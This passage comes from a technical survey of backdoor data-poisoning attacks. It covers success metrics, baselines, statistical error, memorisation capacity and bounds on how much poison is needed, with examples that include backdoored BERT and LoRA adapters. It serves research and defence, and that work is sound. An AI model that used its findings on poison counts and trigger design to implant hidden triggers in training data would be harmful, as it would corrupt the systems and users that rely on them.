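These differences affect which attacks each definition covers. Manoj and Blum's definition excludes FLIP because FLIP's poisoned training images carry no trigger, but Yu and colleagues' two errors can still be computed for the network FLIP produces. Manoj and Blum also require a perfect fit, which rules out data with overlapping classes. Wang and colleagues allow overlap because they compare the learner's estimate with the true probability rather than with a single correct label.

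If an attack's ASR stays at 95% however much data the learner has, it satisfies Manoj and Blum's condition on triggered inputs with $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}=0.05$. But it fails under Wang and colleagues' definition if the clean model's risk tends to zero, because the backdoor risk stays above a fixed positive number and the ratio of backdoor risk to clean risk grows without limit.

The definitions also treat unlucky training sets differently. Suppose one attack reaches an ASR of 95% on every training set, and another reaches 100% on 95% of training sets and 0% on the rest. Both average 95%, but with $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, only the first attack meets Manoj and Blum's condition on triggered inputs. Each kind of guarantee implies a weaker one of the other kind. A guarantee with parameters $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ and $\delta$ limits the average failure rate to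 $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}+\delta$. By Markov's inequality, an average failure rate of $r$ implies a failure rate of at most $r/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $r=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, this guarantees an ASR of only 50%, with probability at least 90%.

Peinemann and colleagues object to the unspecified constant $C$ in Wang and colleagues' definition, because an attack can satisfy the definition with a very large $C$ and no meaningful limit on the backdoor risk. Suppose the clean model's risk is $1/\sqrt n$ and $C=50$. At $n=10{,}000$ the clean risk is 0.01, so the definition allows a backdoor risk of up to 0.5. At $n=1{,}000{,}000$ it allows only 0.05. If the clean risk tends to zero as $n$ grows, the backdoor risk must also tend to zero for any fixed $C$, so the objection matters most at realistic sample sizes or when the clean risk levels off above zero. Peinemann and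 colleagues' own definition allows a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on triggered inputs, but does not specify how large the bound on the clean risk may be.

### Which triggered inputs to count

An input that already belongs to class $t$ should get the label $t$ with or without the trigger, so counting that label as a successful attack would attribute a correct prediction to the attack.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them in class $t$. When every image carries the trigger, an unpoisoned model labels all 1,000 of those correctly and misclassifies 180 of the other 9,000 as $t$. The correct ASR excludes images whose true class is $t$, so it is $180/9{,}000=2\%$. Including them gives $(180+1{,}000)/10{,}000=11.8\%$.

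In general, let $\pi_t$ be the share of inputs in class $t$ and $k$ the fraction of them that the model still labels $t$ when triggered. The rate over all inputs is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}}=(1-\pi_t)\,\text{ASR}+\pi_t k.$$

The error is largest for weak attacks and for problems with few classes. It raises an ASR of 95% to only 95.5% with ten balanced classes and $k=1$, but it raises an ASR of 2% to 51% with two balanced classes. In the running example, the clean classifier $w=(1,0)$ scores 50% on this measure because it correctly labels $(1,1)$ as $+1$.

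The same formula converts a theorem about Yu and colleagues' poison population error into one about the ASR. If that error is at most $e$, then

$$\text{ASR}\ge 1-\frac{e}{1-\pi_t}.$$

A poison population error of 5% guarantees an ASR of at least 94.4% with ten balanced classes, but only 90% with two. A high ASR doesn't guarantee a low error, because a trigger could send every other class to $t$ and also make the model mislabel class $t$, giving an ASR of 100% and a poison population error as high as $\pi_t$. Including class $t$ matters less for Wang and colleagues, since a small risk over all classes implies a small risk over the other classes, up to a factor of $1/(1-\pi_t)$ that their constant absorbs.

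When the attacker attacks inputs from a single source class, as in Dey and Islam's experiments, the denominator of the ASR includes only triggered inputs from that class. When the target is a function $g$ of the true label, the analogous rate is $\Pr[f(\tau(x))=g(y)\mid g(y)\neq y]$. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose any target at test time. They compute an ASR for each target class and report the average, which can hide a class for which the attack works badly.

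### The clean model's rate as a baseline

Excluding class $t$ does not remove every success unrelated to poisoning, because a strong enough trigger can change the output of a model trained on clean data, even if the trigger does not change the true label.

For a linear classifier, adding $s v$ to an input changes its score from $w\cdot x$ to $w\cdot x+s(w\cdot v)$. If $w\cdot v$ is positive, any negative score becomes positive once $s$ exceeds $|w\cdot x|/(w\cdot v)$. Suppose gradient descent on the clean data of the running example ends at $w=(1,0.1)$, with $w_2$ unchanged from its starting value. This classifier has perfect clean accuracy. A trigger that adds $(0,12)$ does not change the true label, but it moves $(-1,0)$ to $(-1,12)$, whose score is $-1+1.2=0.2$, so the ASR is 100% with no poisoned examples.

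The clean model's rate on triggered inputs matters for attacks that use a random direction and do not limit the trigger's length. A random direction has a positive inner product with a fixed, nonzero $w$ half the time, so a long enough trigger would flip the prediction of a clean linear classifier with weights $w$ in half of all draws. Peinemann and colleagues use a random direction in their attack and measure this rate in their experiments, but their formal definition of success does not include it.

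The quantity to report alongside the ASR is therefore $\text{ASR}(f_c)$, measured with the same trigger on the same test inputs. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, propose the attack success rate difference,

$$\text{ASRD}=|\text{ASR}(f_p)-\text{ASR}(f_c)|.$$

Some attacks on text classifiers use a style or a sentence structure as the trigger. One attack rewrites sentences as poetry. On a hate-speech dataset, a poisoned version of the language model BERT gave the target label to 90.04% of the rewritten sentences, but a clean version did so for 88.55%. For an attack that changes sentence structure, the poisoned and clean rates were 98.18% and 25.46% on film reviews, and 99.19% and 3.76% on a dataset of offensive language. The three attack success rates are all above 90%, but they exceed the clean rates by about 1.5, 73 and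 95 points.

Shen and colleagues give two reasons for the high clean rates. Rewriting produces sentences unlike the training data, which a clean model may misclassify. It also sometimes changes a sentence's meaning so that the target label becomes correct, in which case the trigger does not preserve labels.

The absolute value in their formula is a mistake for this purpose. If poisoning lowered the rate from 60% to 20%, the formula would give the attack a score of 40 points, even though the trigger had become less effective. The signed difference avoids this, but it is a net figure, raised by inputs that only the poisoned model classifies as $t$ and lowered by inputs that only the clean model classifies as $t$. It also can't rise far above zero when the clean rate is already near 100%, so it helps to report both rates too.

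A backdoor can be real even when the clean rate is high. Huang and colleagues compute triggers to push inputs towards the target on a clean network, then poison the training data to strengthen the effect. They acknowledge that such triggers sometimes work without poisoning, and they measure how much poisoning adds. The attack can be useful to an attacker either way, but only the increase is evidence that training on the poisoned data created a vulnerability.

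The baseline also varies between classes. Dey and Islam trained a network on correct labels and found that it classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, because it sometimes confuses dogs and cats anyway. After they deleted suspicious training examples and retrained, FLIP's success rate was 0.2% for trucks, which is almost at the baseline, and 24.3% for dogs, which is about 18 percentage points above it.

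*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses another correction, counting only inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly without the trigger. This excludes dogs that the model would have classified as cats anyway, but it still counts flips that the trigger causes in a clean model. For example, the classifier $w=(1,0.1)$ classifies every ordinary input correctly, so its filtered rate is still 100%. The filter also selects different inputs for each model, which makes models harder to compare.

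### Estimating the two rates

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so experimenters estimate them from test inputs. If the test inputs are independent and the model is fixed, the number of successes in $N$ trials is binomial, and an estimated rate $\hat p$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$. For 855 successes in 900 trials,

$$\hat p=0.95,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{900}}\approx0.0073.$$

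The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 93.6% to 96.4%. The formula is unreliable when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. With 900 successes in 900 trials, it gives a standard error of zero, but a true failure rate as high as 0.33% would still produce a perfect score one time in twenty.

A drop in clean accuracy is easier to measure if both models see the same test set. Let $b$ be the number of inputs that only the clean model gets right and $c$ the number that only the poisoned model gets right. The estimated drop is $(b-c)/N$, with standard error

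$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

With $N=10{,}000$, $b=150$ and $c=100$, the drop is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.16 points. Two separate test sets of that size, at accuracies near 90%, would give a standard error of about 0.42 points, too large to establish a half-point drop.

These measurements describe one trained model. Another training run may use different initial weights, a different order of examples or different poisoned examples, and testing the same model on more images does not measure that variation. In Dey and Islam's experiment with images of dogs and cats, the attack's success rate after the defence had a mean of 24.3% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three training runs. They used the same 1,000 test images each time, so the spread comes from training. With only three runs, a 95% interval for the mean is about 18% to 31%. Without the defence,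 the mean was 94.7% and the standard deviation was 0.4 points.

Results can vary little between runs when an attack is much stronger than it needs to be. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports five runs of each of four attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. For three of the attacks, clean accuracy and ASR varied by less than half a percentage point. At low poisoning rates, it matters more which examples are poisoned. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that results fluctuated widely when an attack was repeated. It also found clear differences between methods of selecting the examples at a rate of 1%, which mostly disappeared at 10%.

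A single run at each poison count can make a gradual change in attack success look abrupt. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies attacks on adapters, small sets of extra weights for a language model. With one run at each count, success jumped from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25. The paper notes that this could reflect either a sharp threshold or a smooth curve with large variation between runs. It then tests more closely spaced counts using several random seeds, the numbers that initialise a run's random choices. Each run's seed controls the choice of poisoned examples, the initial weights and the order of the data, so the spread in results combines the effects of all three.

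### Poisoning 5%, 10% and 20% of a training set

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, applied these measures to a simple attack. They drew 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (ten kinds of clothing in the same format). They stamped a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of randomly chosen images from outside class 0, and relabelled these images as class 0. On each dataset they trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest of 100 decision trees. They measured the ASR only on test images from the nine classes other than class 0.

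The table gives their results in per cent, with the three values in each cell for poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 90.10 / 89.80 / 89.80 | 98.56 / 98.89 / 98.84 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00 | 83.30 / 84.15 / 82.85 | 99.61 / 99.56 / 99.56 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 94.80 / 94.45 / 94.25 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
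| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 82.30 / 82.50 / 82.00 | 96.67 / 98.83 / 98.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65 | 76.15 / 76.40 / 73.35 | 99.28 / 99.50 / 99.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 84.55 / 83.85 / 84.45 | 99.22 / 100 / 100 |

With 2,000 test images, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so most of the changes in clean accuracy are too small to interpret, including the three increases. The clearest loss is 3.3 points, for the SVM on Fashion-MNIST at 20% poisoning. The lowest ASR, 96.67%, is about 60 failures among 1,800 images, with a standard error of 0.4 points. Every attack is already close to the maximum ASR at 5% poisoning, so the experiment can't show whether a lower rate would have been enough. Khan and Abusaqer used one fixed random seed, so their results also can't be used to estimate variation between runs.

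Khan and Abusaqer trained a clean version of each model but did not report how often it assigns stamped images to class 0. This rate might not be negligible for the two linear models, because they standardise the pixels before training these models, subtracting each pixel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A pixel that is fully lit in just one of 8,000 training images has a standard deviation of about 0.011, so lighting it at test time gives a standardised value of about 89. Even a small weight on such a pixel could then change the prediction. Running the existing clean models on the stamped test images would show how much of the ASR comes from the poison.

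## When ERM can fit the task and the backdoor together

Return to the running example, with its 100 clean examples at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and $m$ poisoned copies of $(-1,1)$ labelled $+1$. Suppose the learner minimises the 0-1 loss exactly, with a score of zero counting as an error. Fitting the clean examples requires $w_1>0$, and fitting the poisoned ones requires $w_2-w_1>0$. With at least one poisoned example, the classifiers with zero training error are therefore exactly those with

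$$w_2>w_1>0.$$

Each of them, including $w=(1,2)$, has a clean accuracy and an ASR of 1. Any $m \ge 1$ gives the same result, because extra copies of a point impose the same condition as one copy.

If the class contains only classifiers with $w_2=0$, they ignore the second coordinate and must give $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$ the same label. With $m=10$, any $w_1>0$ misclassifies the 10 poisoned examples out of 110, a training error of 9.1%, while any $w_1<0$ misclassifies the 100 clean ones. ERM therefore chooses $w_1>0$, and the attack fails. With more than 100 poisoned copies, ERM would choose $w_1<0$, but that classifier would get every ordinary input wrong, so the attack would still not create a backdoor.

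Both hypothesis classes contain a perfect classifier for the ordinary task, but only the larger one contains a classifier that also applies a second rule to triggered inputs.

### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum measure this room with a quantity they call memorisation capacity. Fix a true classifier $h^*$, a distribution $D$ and a family $\mathcal C$ of subsets of $X$. The class $H$ can memorise $k$ sets from $\mathcal C$ if the family contains nonempty, pairwise disjoint sets $X_1,\dots,X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k\in\{-1,+1\}$, some $f\in H$ satisfies

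$$f(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\ i=1,\dots,k,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}[f(x)=h^*(x)]=1.$$

The memorisation capacity $\text{mcap}(h^*,H,\mathcal C)$ is the largest such $k$.

Every memorised set $X_1$ has probability zero under $D$. Take one classifier that labels all of $X_1$ as $+1$ and another that labels all of it as $-1$. Both agree with $h^*$ with probability 1, so they disagree with each other with probability 0. Since they disagree on all of $X_1$, it must also have probability 0.

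In the running example, let $\mathcal C$ contain every measurable subset of the plane. The full class then has capacity exactly 1. A classifier that agrees with $h^*$ on $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ must have $w_1>0$, but $w_2$ is free. Rescaling the weights so that $w_1=1$ gives a point $(a,c)$ the score $a+w_2c$, so if $c\neq0$ the learner can give the point either label by changing $w_2$. For $(-1,1)$, setting $w_2=2$ gives $+1$ and $w_2=0$ gives $-1$, so the capacity is at least 1. Memorising two sets would require all four combinations of labels on a pair of points. But as $w_2$ increases from $-\infty$ to $\infty$, each point's label changes at most once, so the pair takes at most three combinations and the capacity is at most 1.

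In the restricted class, every classifier that agrees with $h^*$ has $w_1>0$ and $w_2=0$. These are all the same function, $\text{sign}(x_1)$, so no point can receive two different labels and the capacity is 0.

Memorisation capacity never exceeds the VC dimension, because if $H$ can memorise $k$ sets, it can label $k$ points, one from each set, in all $2^k$ ways. The two can be equal. For example, if $D$ always produces the origin, the ordinary task barely constrains a linear classifier, which can still label the $d$ unit vectors in every possible way. In the running example, the full class has VC dimension 2 and capacity 1, and the restricted class has VC dimension 1 and capacity 0. In both cases the ordinary task fixes the sign of $w_1$, which removes one degree of freedom.

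### Why a capacity of one is enough

For a backdoor, the sets that matter are those a trigger can produce. Let $N_t$ be the support of $D$ among inputs whose true label is not $t$, which is roughly the set of all non-target inputs that can occur. A trigger $\tau$ turns it into $\tau(N_t)$. Let $\mathcal C$ now contain the set $\tau(N_t)$ for each trigger the attacker may use. Manoj and Blum prove that if $\text{mcap}(h^*,H,\mathcal C)\ge1$, then for some permitted trigger it is enough to add

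$$m\ \ge\ c\,\frac{\text{VC}(H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}$$

poisoned examples, where $c$ is a constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$, ERM then returns a classifier with an ASR of at least $1-\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$, however many clean examples it also has. (For an arbitrary class and an arbitrary ERM, the VC term needs the extra factor $\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{adv}})$.)

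Because $H$ can memorise $\tau(N_t)$, it contains, by definition, a classifier $g$ that assigns the label $t$ to every point in this set and agrees with $h^*$ on ordinary inputs with probability 1. So $g$ makes no errors on the clean or poisoned examples. The minimum training error is therefore zero, so any classifier ERM returns also fits both groups perfectly.

Since $g$ also labels the distribution of triggered inputs perfectly, the realisable guarantee applies to the poisoned examples alone. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in $H$ that fits all $m$ poisoned examples, including ERM's output, assigns $t$ to at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ of triggered inputs.

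This step does not depend on the number of clean examples. Adding clean examples can only remove classifiers from the set with zero training error, so any property that holds for every classifier fitting the poisoned examples still holds for those that remain.

The dependence on $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ and $\delta$ becomes visible if the inputs in the running example vary. As in the first version of the plane example, let $x_1$ be uniform on $[-2,-1]\cup[1,2]$, so that the poisoned examples are points $(x_1,1)$ with $x_1$ between $-2$ and $-1$. A single clean example forces $w_1>0$, and further ones add nothing. Fitting the poison requires $w_2/w_1$ to exceed the largest $|x_1|$ among the poisoned examples. The least favourable minimiser has a ratio just above that value, and it fails on triggered inputs that lie further out. Its failure rate exceeds $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ only if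 none of the $m$ draws lands in the outermost fraction $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ of the interval, which has probability

$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{adv}})^m.$$

For $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}=\delta=0.05$, the attacker needs $m=59$. The general ERM formula, with constants set to one, gives about 180.

Manoj and Blum's proof of their bound on $m$ shows only that this many poisoned examples are enough, not that they are all needed. In the two-point version of the example, one is enough. Manoj and Blum write the bound with $\Omega$, which usually marks a lower bound, and Peinemann and colleagues describe it as the number required.

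The argument extends to several backdoors at once. If the capacity is at least $k$, the attacker can implant $k$ triggers, each with its own target label, by replacing $\log(1/\delta)$ with $\log(k/\delta)$ in the sample size for each trigger.

### What a capacity of zero rules out

Manoj and Blum also prove a converse. If the capacity for the same family $\mathcal C$ is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success (Problem 2), which requires, among other things, a perfect joint fit.

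The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the capacity is zero and an attack succeeds however small the permitted errors are. If the triggered set $\tau(N_t)$ had positive probability $\mu$ under $D$, a classifier that labelled nearly all of it $t$ would be wrong on nearly a fraction $\mu$ of ordinary inputs, so its clean error could not be arbitrarily small. The set must therefore have probability zero. The backdoored classifier labels the set $t$, while $h^*$ gives it the other label because the trigger preserves labels. Both classifiers agree with $h^*$ on ordinary inputs, so $H$ can memorise the set and the capacity is at least 1, which contradicts the assumption.

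The last step has a gap because it assumes that a single classifier labels the entire triggered set $t$. Problem 2 provides only a classifier for each training sample, and different samples may need different classifiers.

When the data are unbounded, an attack can meet Problem 2 even though the capacity for $\mathcal C$ is zero. Keep the linear classifiers of the running example, but let $|x_1|$ be 1 plus an exponential random variable, with either sign equally likely. The attacker may add $(0,1)$ or leave the input alone. To label every triggered negative $+1$, a classifier would need $w_2>w_1|x_1|$ for arbitrarily large $|x_1|$. No classifier with $w_1>0$ can do this, so the capacity is zero. But any finite sample has a largest $|x_1|$, so a classifier with a large enough $w_2$ can fit the sample. The calculation that gave 59 poisoned examples still applies, because it depends only on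 how the draws rank among triggered inputs.

The converse is therefore false as stated. It also conflicts with Manoj and Blum's theorem about linear classifiers on a subspace, in the same paper, which does not require bounded data and implies that this attack succeeds. Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), repeats the proof unchanged.

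One way to repair this example is to enlarge $\mathcal C$ to also include subsets containing all but a small fraction of the triggered inputs. A classifier with $w_2>Bw_1$ labels every triggered negative with $|x_1|\le B$ as $+1$, so the capacity becomes 1. The problem does not arise if $D$ has only finitely many possible inputs. In that case, if the error limits are small enough, the learned classifier must give $t$ to every possible triggered input and the correct label to every ordinary one, so a single classifier labels the whole set.

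### Capacity in four learning problems

**Linear classifiers on a subspace.** Suppose the ordinary inputs lie in an $s$-dimensional subspace of $\mathbb R^d$ and have bounded length. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity is at least $d-s$. Let $v_1,\dots,v_{d-s}$ be perpendicular unit vectors that are also perpendicular to the subspace, and let trigger $i$ add $s_iv_i$, where $s_i>0$ is its strength. If $w^*$ is the weight vector of $h^*$ and $|w^*\cdot x|\le B$ for all ordinary inputs, take

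$$w=w^*+2B\sum_{i=1}^{d-s}\frac{b_i}{s_i}v_i.$$

On an ordinary input the added terms contribute nothing, so the score is still $w^*\cdot x$. On an input with trigger $j$ the score is $w^*\cdot x+2Bb_j$, which has the sign of $b_j$. (Any component of $w^*$ outside the subspace must be removed first, which leaves the labels of ordinary inputs unchanged.) In the running example, $d=2$, $s=1$, $B=1$ and the trigger strength is 1. With $b_1=+1$, the formula gives $w=(1,2)$.

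If 60 of the 784 pixels in a digit image were always dark, a linear classifier separating two digits could contain 60 independent single-pixel backdoors without changing its output on any ordinary image. Peinemann and colleagues prove a related result for regularised linear learners. If the poisoned example points in a direction in which the clean data have no component, the optimal classifiers trained with and without that example give the same outputs on clean inputs.

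**Random triggers.** An attacker who does not know the subspace can try a random unit vector. The part of it that lies inside the subspace has a typical length of $\sqrt{s/d}$. If this is less than the margin $\gamma$, the distance from the ordinary inputs to the decision boundary, the trigger cannot push an ordinary input across the boundary, assuming that $w^*$ lies in the subspace. The rest of the trigger lies outside the subspace, where a classifier is free to put extra weight. Manoj and Blum require the dimension $d$ to be at least of order

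$$\frac{s\log(s/\delta)}{\gamma^2},\qquad\text{which the thesis improves to}\qquad \frac{s+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2}.$$

The earlier proof bounds each of the $s$ coordinates separately and then combines the bounds, which introduces a logarithmic factor. Manoj bounds the length of the whole projection directly. For $s=50$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, with constants set to one, the required dimension falls from about 34,500 to 5,300. Both versions state the number of poisoned examples in terms of the permitted clean error, although the ASR condition requires $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$.

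**Linear classifiers on a convex body.** Suppose ordinary inputs fill a convex region, with positive probability in every small ball, and exclude only the points exactly on the decision boundary. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity is then zero for linear classifiers without an intercept. A linear classifier that agrees with $h^*$ with probability 1 must agree with it everywhere in the interior of each class. If it labelled a positive point $x$ on the outer edge of the region as negative, it would also label as negative the whole line segment from $x$ to a point inside the negative class. But that segment passes through the interior of the positive class, where the classifier must label every point positive.

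Now suppose ordinary inputs are uniform on the square $[-1,1]^2$ and the correct label is still $\text{sign}(x_1)$. The backdoored classifier $w=(1,2)$ mislabels 37.5% of them, and any classifier with nonzero $w_2$ mislabels some.

This result depends on having ordinary inputs arbitrarily close to the decision boundary. Without them, a linear classifier can have a backdoor even when the data leave no direction unused. For example, suppose the ordinary inputs fill two rectangles, with $x_1$ in $[-2,-1]$ or $[1,2]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1,1]$. The data vary in both dimensions, but the gap between the classes leaves room to tilt the boundary. The classifier $w=(1,0.8)$ labels every ordinary input correctly, with scores at least 0.2 from zero. A trigger that adds $(0,4)$ gives every negative input a score of at least $-2+0.8\times3=0.4$, so the attack succeeds on all of them.

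**Functions with few sign changes.** Let the distribution $D$ of ordinary inputs be uniform on $[0,1]$. The true classifier switches label $a$ times along the interval, and the learner may use any function that switches at most $b$ times. Giving one isolated point the wrong label takes two extra switches, so the capacity is at least $\lfloor(b-a)/2\rfloor$. With $a=1$ and $b=7$, the learner can memorise three points. The capacity is positive even though $D$ covers the whole input space, because a single point has probability zero. A trigger could exploit such a point by replacing every non-target input with it.

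Manoj and Blum state this result for $a\le b+2$, and Manoj keeps the condition. But if $a$ exceeds $b$, the true classifier may lie outside the learner's class, which would violate the realisability assumption. The bound is useful only when $b\ge a+2$.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Realisability is the reason that $m$ does not depend on the number of clean examples. Suppose the classes overlap, so that even the best classifier in $H$ makes some errors. Let $g$ match that classifier on ordinary inputs and label every triggered input $t$. For any classifier $f$, write $\hat R(f)$ for its error rate on the $n_c$ clean examples and $\hat e(f)$ for its error rate on the $m$ poisoned ones. ERM returns some $\hat f$ with no more errors in total than $g$, so

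$$m\,\hat e(\hat f)\le n_c\big(\hat R(g)-\hat R(\hat f)\big).$$

In the realisable case $\hat R(g)=0$, which forces $\hat e(\hat f)=0$. With overlapping classes, $\hat f$ can beat $g$ on this particular clean sample by fitting its noise. Uniform convergence limits that advantage to order $\sqrt{(\text{VC}(H)+\log(1/\delta))/n_c}$, so up to constants

$$\hat e(\hat f)\le\frac{2\sqrt{n_c\,(\text{VC}(H)+\log(1/\delta))}}{m}.$$

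When the amount of clean data quadruples, this argument requires twice as many poisoned examples. The poisoning rate can still tend to zero, but the guarantee no longer covers a fixed number of poisoned examples.

The joint problem can be unrealisable even when the ordinary task is realisable. Suppose one of the 50 clean negatives in the running example is changed to $(-1,1)$, still correctly labelled $-1$, and $D$ produces this point with probability 0.01. This point is like a stop sign that already had a sticker on it. No classifier can fit both the clean and poisoned labels of $(-1,1)$, so Problem 2 rules out the attack. But with two poisoned copies, a classifier with $w_2>w_1>0$ makes one training error and every alternative makes at least two. ERM therefore returns the backdoored classifier, which has a clean accuracy of 99% and an ASR of 100%. Under the threshold definition from the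 previous section, the attack succeeds if $\eta$ is at least one percentage point. Here the attacker needs more poisoned copies than there are natural examples of the trigger, so $m$ must grow in proportion to the clean set.

Exact minimisation matters too, because at a low poisoning rate the overall training error can be small even when the error on the poisoned points is large. A constraint on the weights can also prevent the learner from using the class's full capacity. Suppose the learner in the running example requires every training point to have a score of at least 1 on the correct side and limits the length of $w$ to 1. Then only $w=(1,0)$ fits the clean examples, and no trigger that adds $(0,s)$ can work, however large $s$ is. For norm-limited learners of this kind, Manoj and Blum state their impossibility result for triggers no longer than the margin, but their proof covers any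 trigger shorter than twice the margin. The trigger has to raise the score of a negative input from at most $-1$ to at least $1$, and with weights no longer than $1/\gamma$ this takes a shift of at least $2\gamma$.

The definition of capacity also assumes two labels. With ten digits, the triggered inputs come from nine classes and have nine different correct labels, so $h^*$ does not give the triggered set a single label. The existence proof only needs some classifier in $H$ that assigns the label $t$ to all triggered inputs and agrees with $h^*$ on ordinary ones. Since the ASR depends only on whether the output is $t$, the formula for $m$ can use the VC dimension of the two-label class of functions that indicate whether $f(x)=t$, for $f\in H$.

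### Clean data do not exclude the backdoor

Without poison, zero training error in the running example requires only $w_1>0$, which both $(1,0)$ and $(1,2)$ satisfy. The directions of these minimisers form a half-circle, and the quarter of them with $w_2>w_1$ give classifiers with an ASR of 1. An exact ERM learner that picked a direction uniformly at random from the half-circle would return such a classifier in a quarter of its runs, even without an attack. An exact ERM learner that picked the boundary furthest from the clean points would always choose the direction $(1,0)$.

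The same ambiguity exists whenever the capacity for the triggered sets is at least 1. By definition, $H$ then contains two classifiers that agree with $h^*$ on ordinary inputs but give opposite labels to a whole triggered set. The poison works by ruling out the classifiers without the backdoor.

In the running example, whether an ASR of 1 needs any poison depends on which minimisers a theorem covers:

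| Which minimiser must have an ASR of 1 | No poison | At least one poisoned example |
|---|---|---|
| every minimiser | no | yes |
| at least one minimiser | yes | yes |
| one with a random direction | with probability 1/4 | yes |
| the one with the largest margin | no | yes |

Manoj and Blum's existence theorem covers every minimiser, because the realisable guarantee applies to all classifiers with zero training error at once.

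Covering every minimiser is much harder for a defence. Even if a filter removed all the poison from the running example, an exact ERM learner could still return $(1,2)$. To give a guarantee for this class, a defence has to either specify a selection rule, such as a penalty on the weights, or directly control the classifier's behaviour on triggered inputs, as robust training is meant to do.

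## How much poison is needed and which triggers work

The capacity argument covers learners that fit every training example. Many learners stop with some training error, and that error may fall mostly on the poisoned examples. The theorems in this section relate the learner's overall error to its error on triggered inputs.

### The mixture bound

The bound on error rates under mixing, from the section on what the attacker may change, holds for any loss that is never negative. Let $R_{\text{poi}}(f)$, $R_{\text{cl}}(f)$ and $R_{\text{bd}}(f)$ be the expected losses of $f$ on the poisoned mixture, on clean examples and on backdoor examples. Then

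$$R_{\text{cl}}(f)\le\frac{R_{\text{poi}}(f)}{1-\rho},\qquad R_{\text{bd}}(f)\le\frac{R_{\text{poi}}(f)}{\rho}.$$

If a classifier has an error rate of 0.5% on the poisoned distribution, its backdoor error is at most 50% at $\rho=1\%$ and at most 10% at $\rho=5\%$. The bound on its clean error rises only from 0.505% to 0.526%. Neither backdoor bound can be improved without further assumptions. For example, at $\rho=1\%$, a classifier that gets every clean input right and half the triggered inputs wrong has an error rate of exactly 0.5% on the poisoned distribution.

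As in the previous section, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given backdoor error is fixed if the learner's error on the mixture falls like $1/n$, and grows like $\sqrt n$ if the error falls only like $1/\sqrt n$. With an error of exactly $1/\sqrt n$, guaranteeing a backdoor error of at most 10% takes 1,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, or 10,000 out of a million.

### Overlap between clean and triggered inputs

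If clean and triggered inputs overlap, even the best classifier for the mixture makes errors, and more data cannot push $R_{\text{poi}}$ below that classifier's error. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the learner's prediction with the best possible one. Let $r^{\text{poi}}_n$ be the expected gap between the learner's probability estimate and the true probability under the mixture. The best prediction for the mixture differs from the best prediction for clean data only where triggered inputs overlap with clean ones, so the remaining task is to bound that overlap.

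Let $s$ be the trigger's length. Let $h$ be the probability that an input lies at least $s/4$ from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction, taking the larger value of the two classes. When the loss is the absolute difference between two probabilities, their upper bounds become

$$r^{\text{cl}}_n\le\frac{r^{\text{poi}}_n+h}{1-\rho},\qquad r^{\text{bd}}_n\le\frac{r^{\text{poi}}_n+h}{\rho}.$$

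They assume that each class becomes less dense away from its mean. They also require $s$ to be at least four times the distance, along the trigger's direction, from the target class's mean to the other class's mean. Without this condition, a trigger could carry target-class inputs onto the other class, where the poisoned and clean labels would conflict.

The overlap term is also divided by $\rho$. If the inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ along the trigger, a trigger of length $12\sigma$ gives $h=0.27\%$, which adds 5.4 percentage points to the backdoor bound at $\rho=5\%$ and 27 points at $\rho=1\%$. A trigger of length $8\sigma$ gives $h=4.6\%$, which makes the bound useless at $\rho=1\%$. The real overlap is far smaller, since a cut halfway between two Gaussians $8\sigma$ apart puts only about 0.003% of each on the wrong side. $h$ is larger because its definition uses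 a quarter of the trigger length, which comes from the proof technique.

Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds. If inputs from the non-target class are still fairly common one trigger length from their mean, a learner that predicts the mixture well must do badly on both clean and triggered inputs. From the two sets of bounds, they conclude that the poisoning rate, the trigger's direction and length, and the distribution of clean data determine an attack's success.

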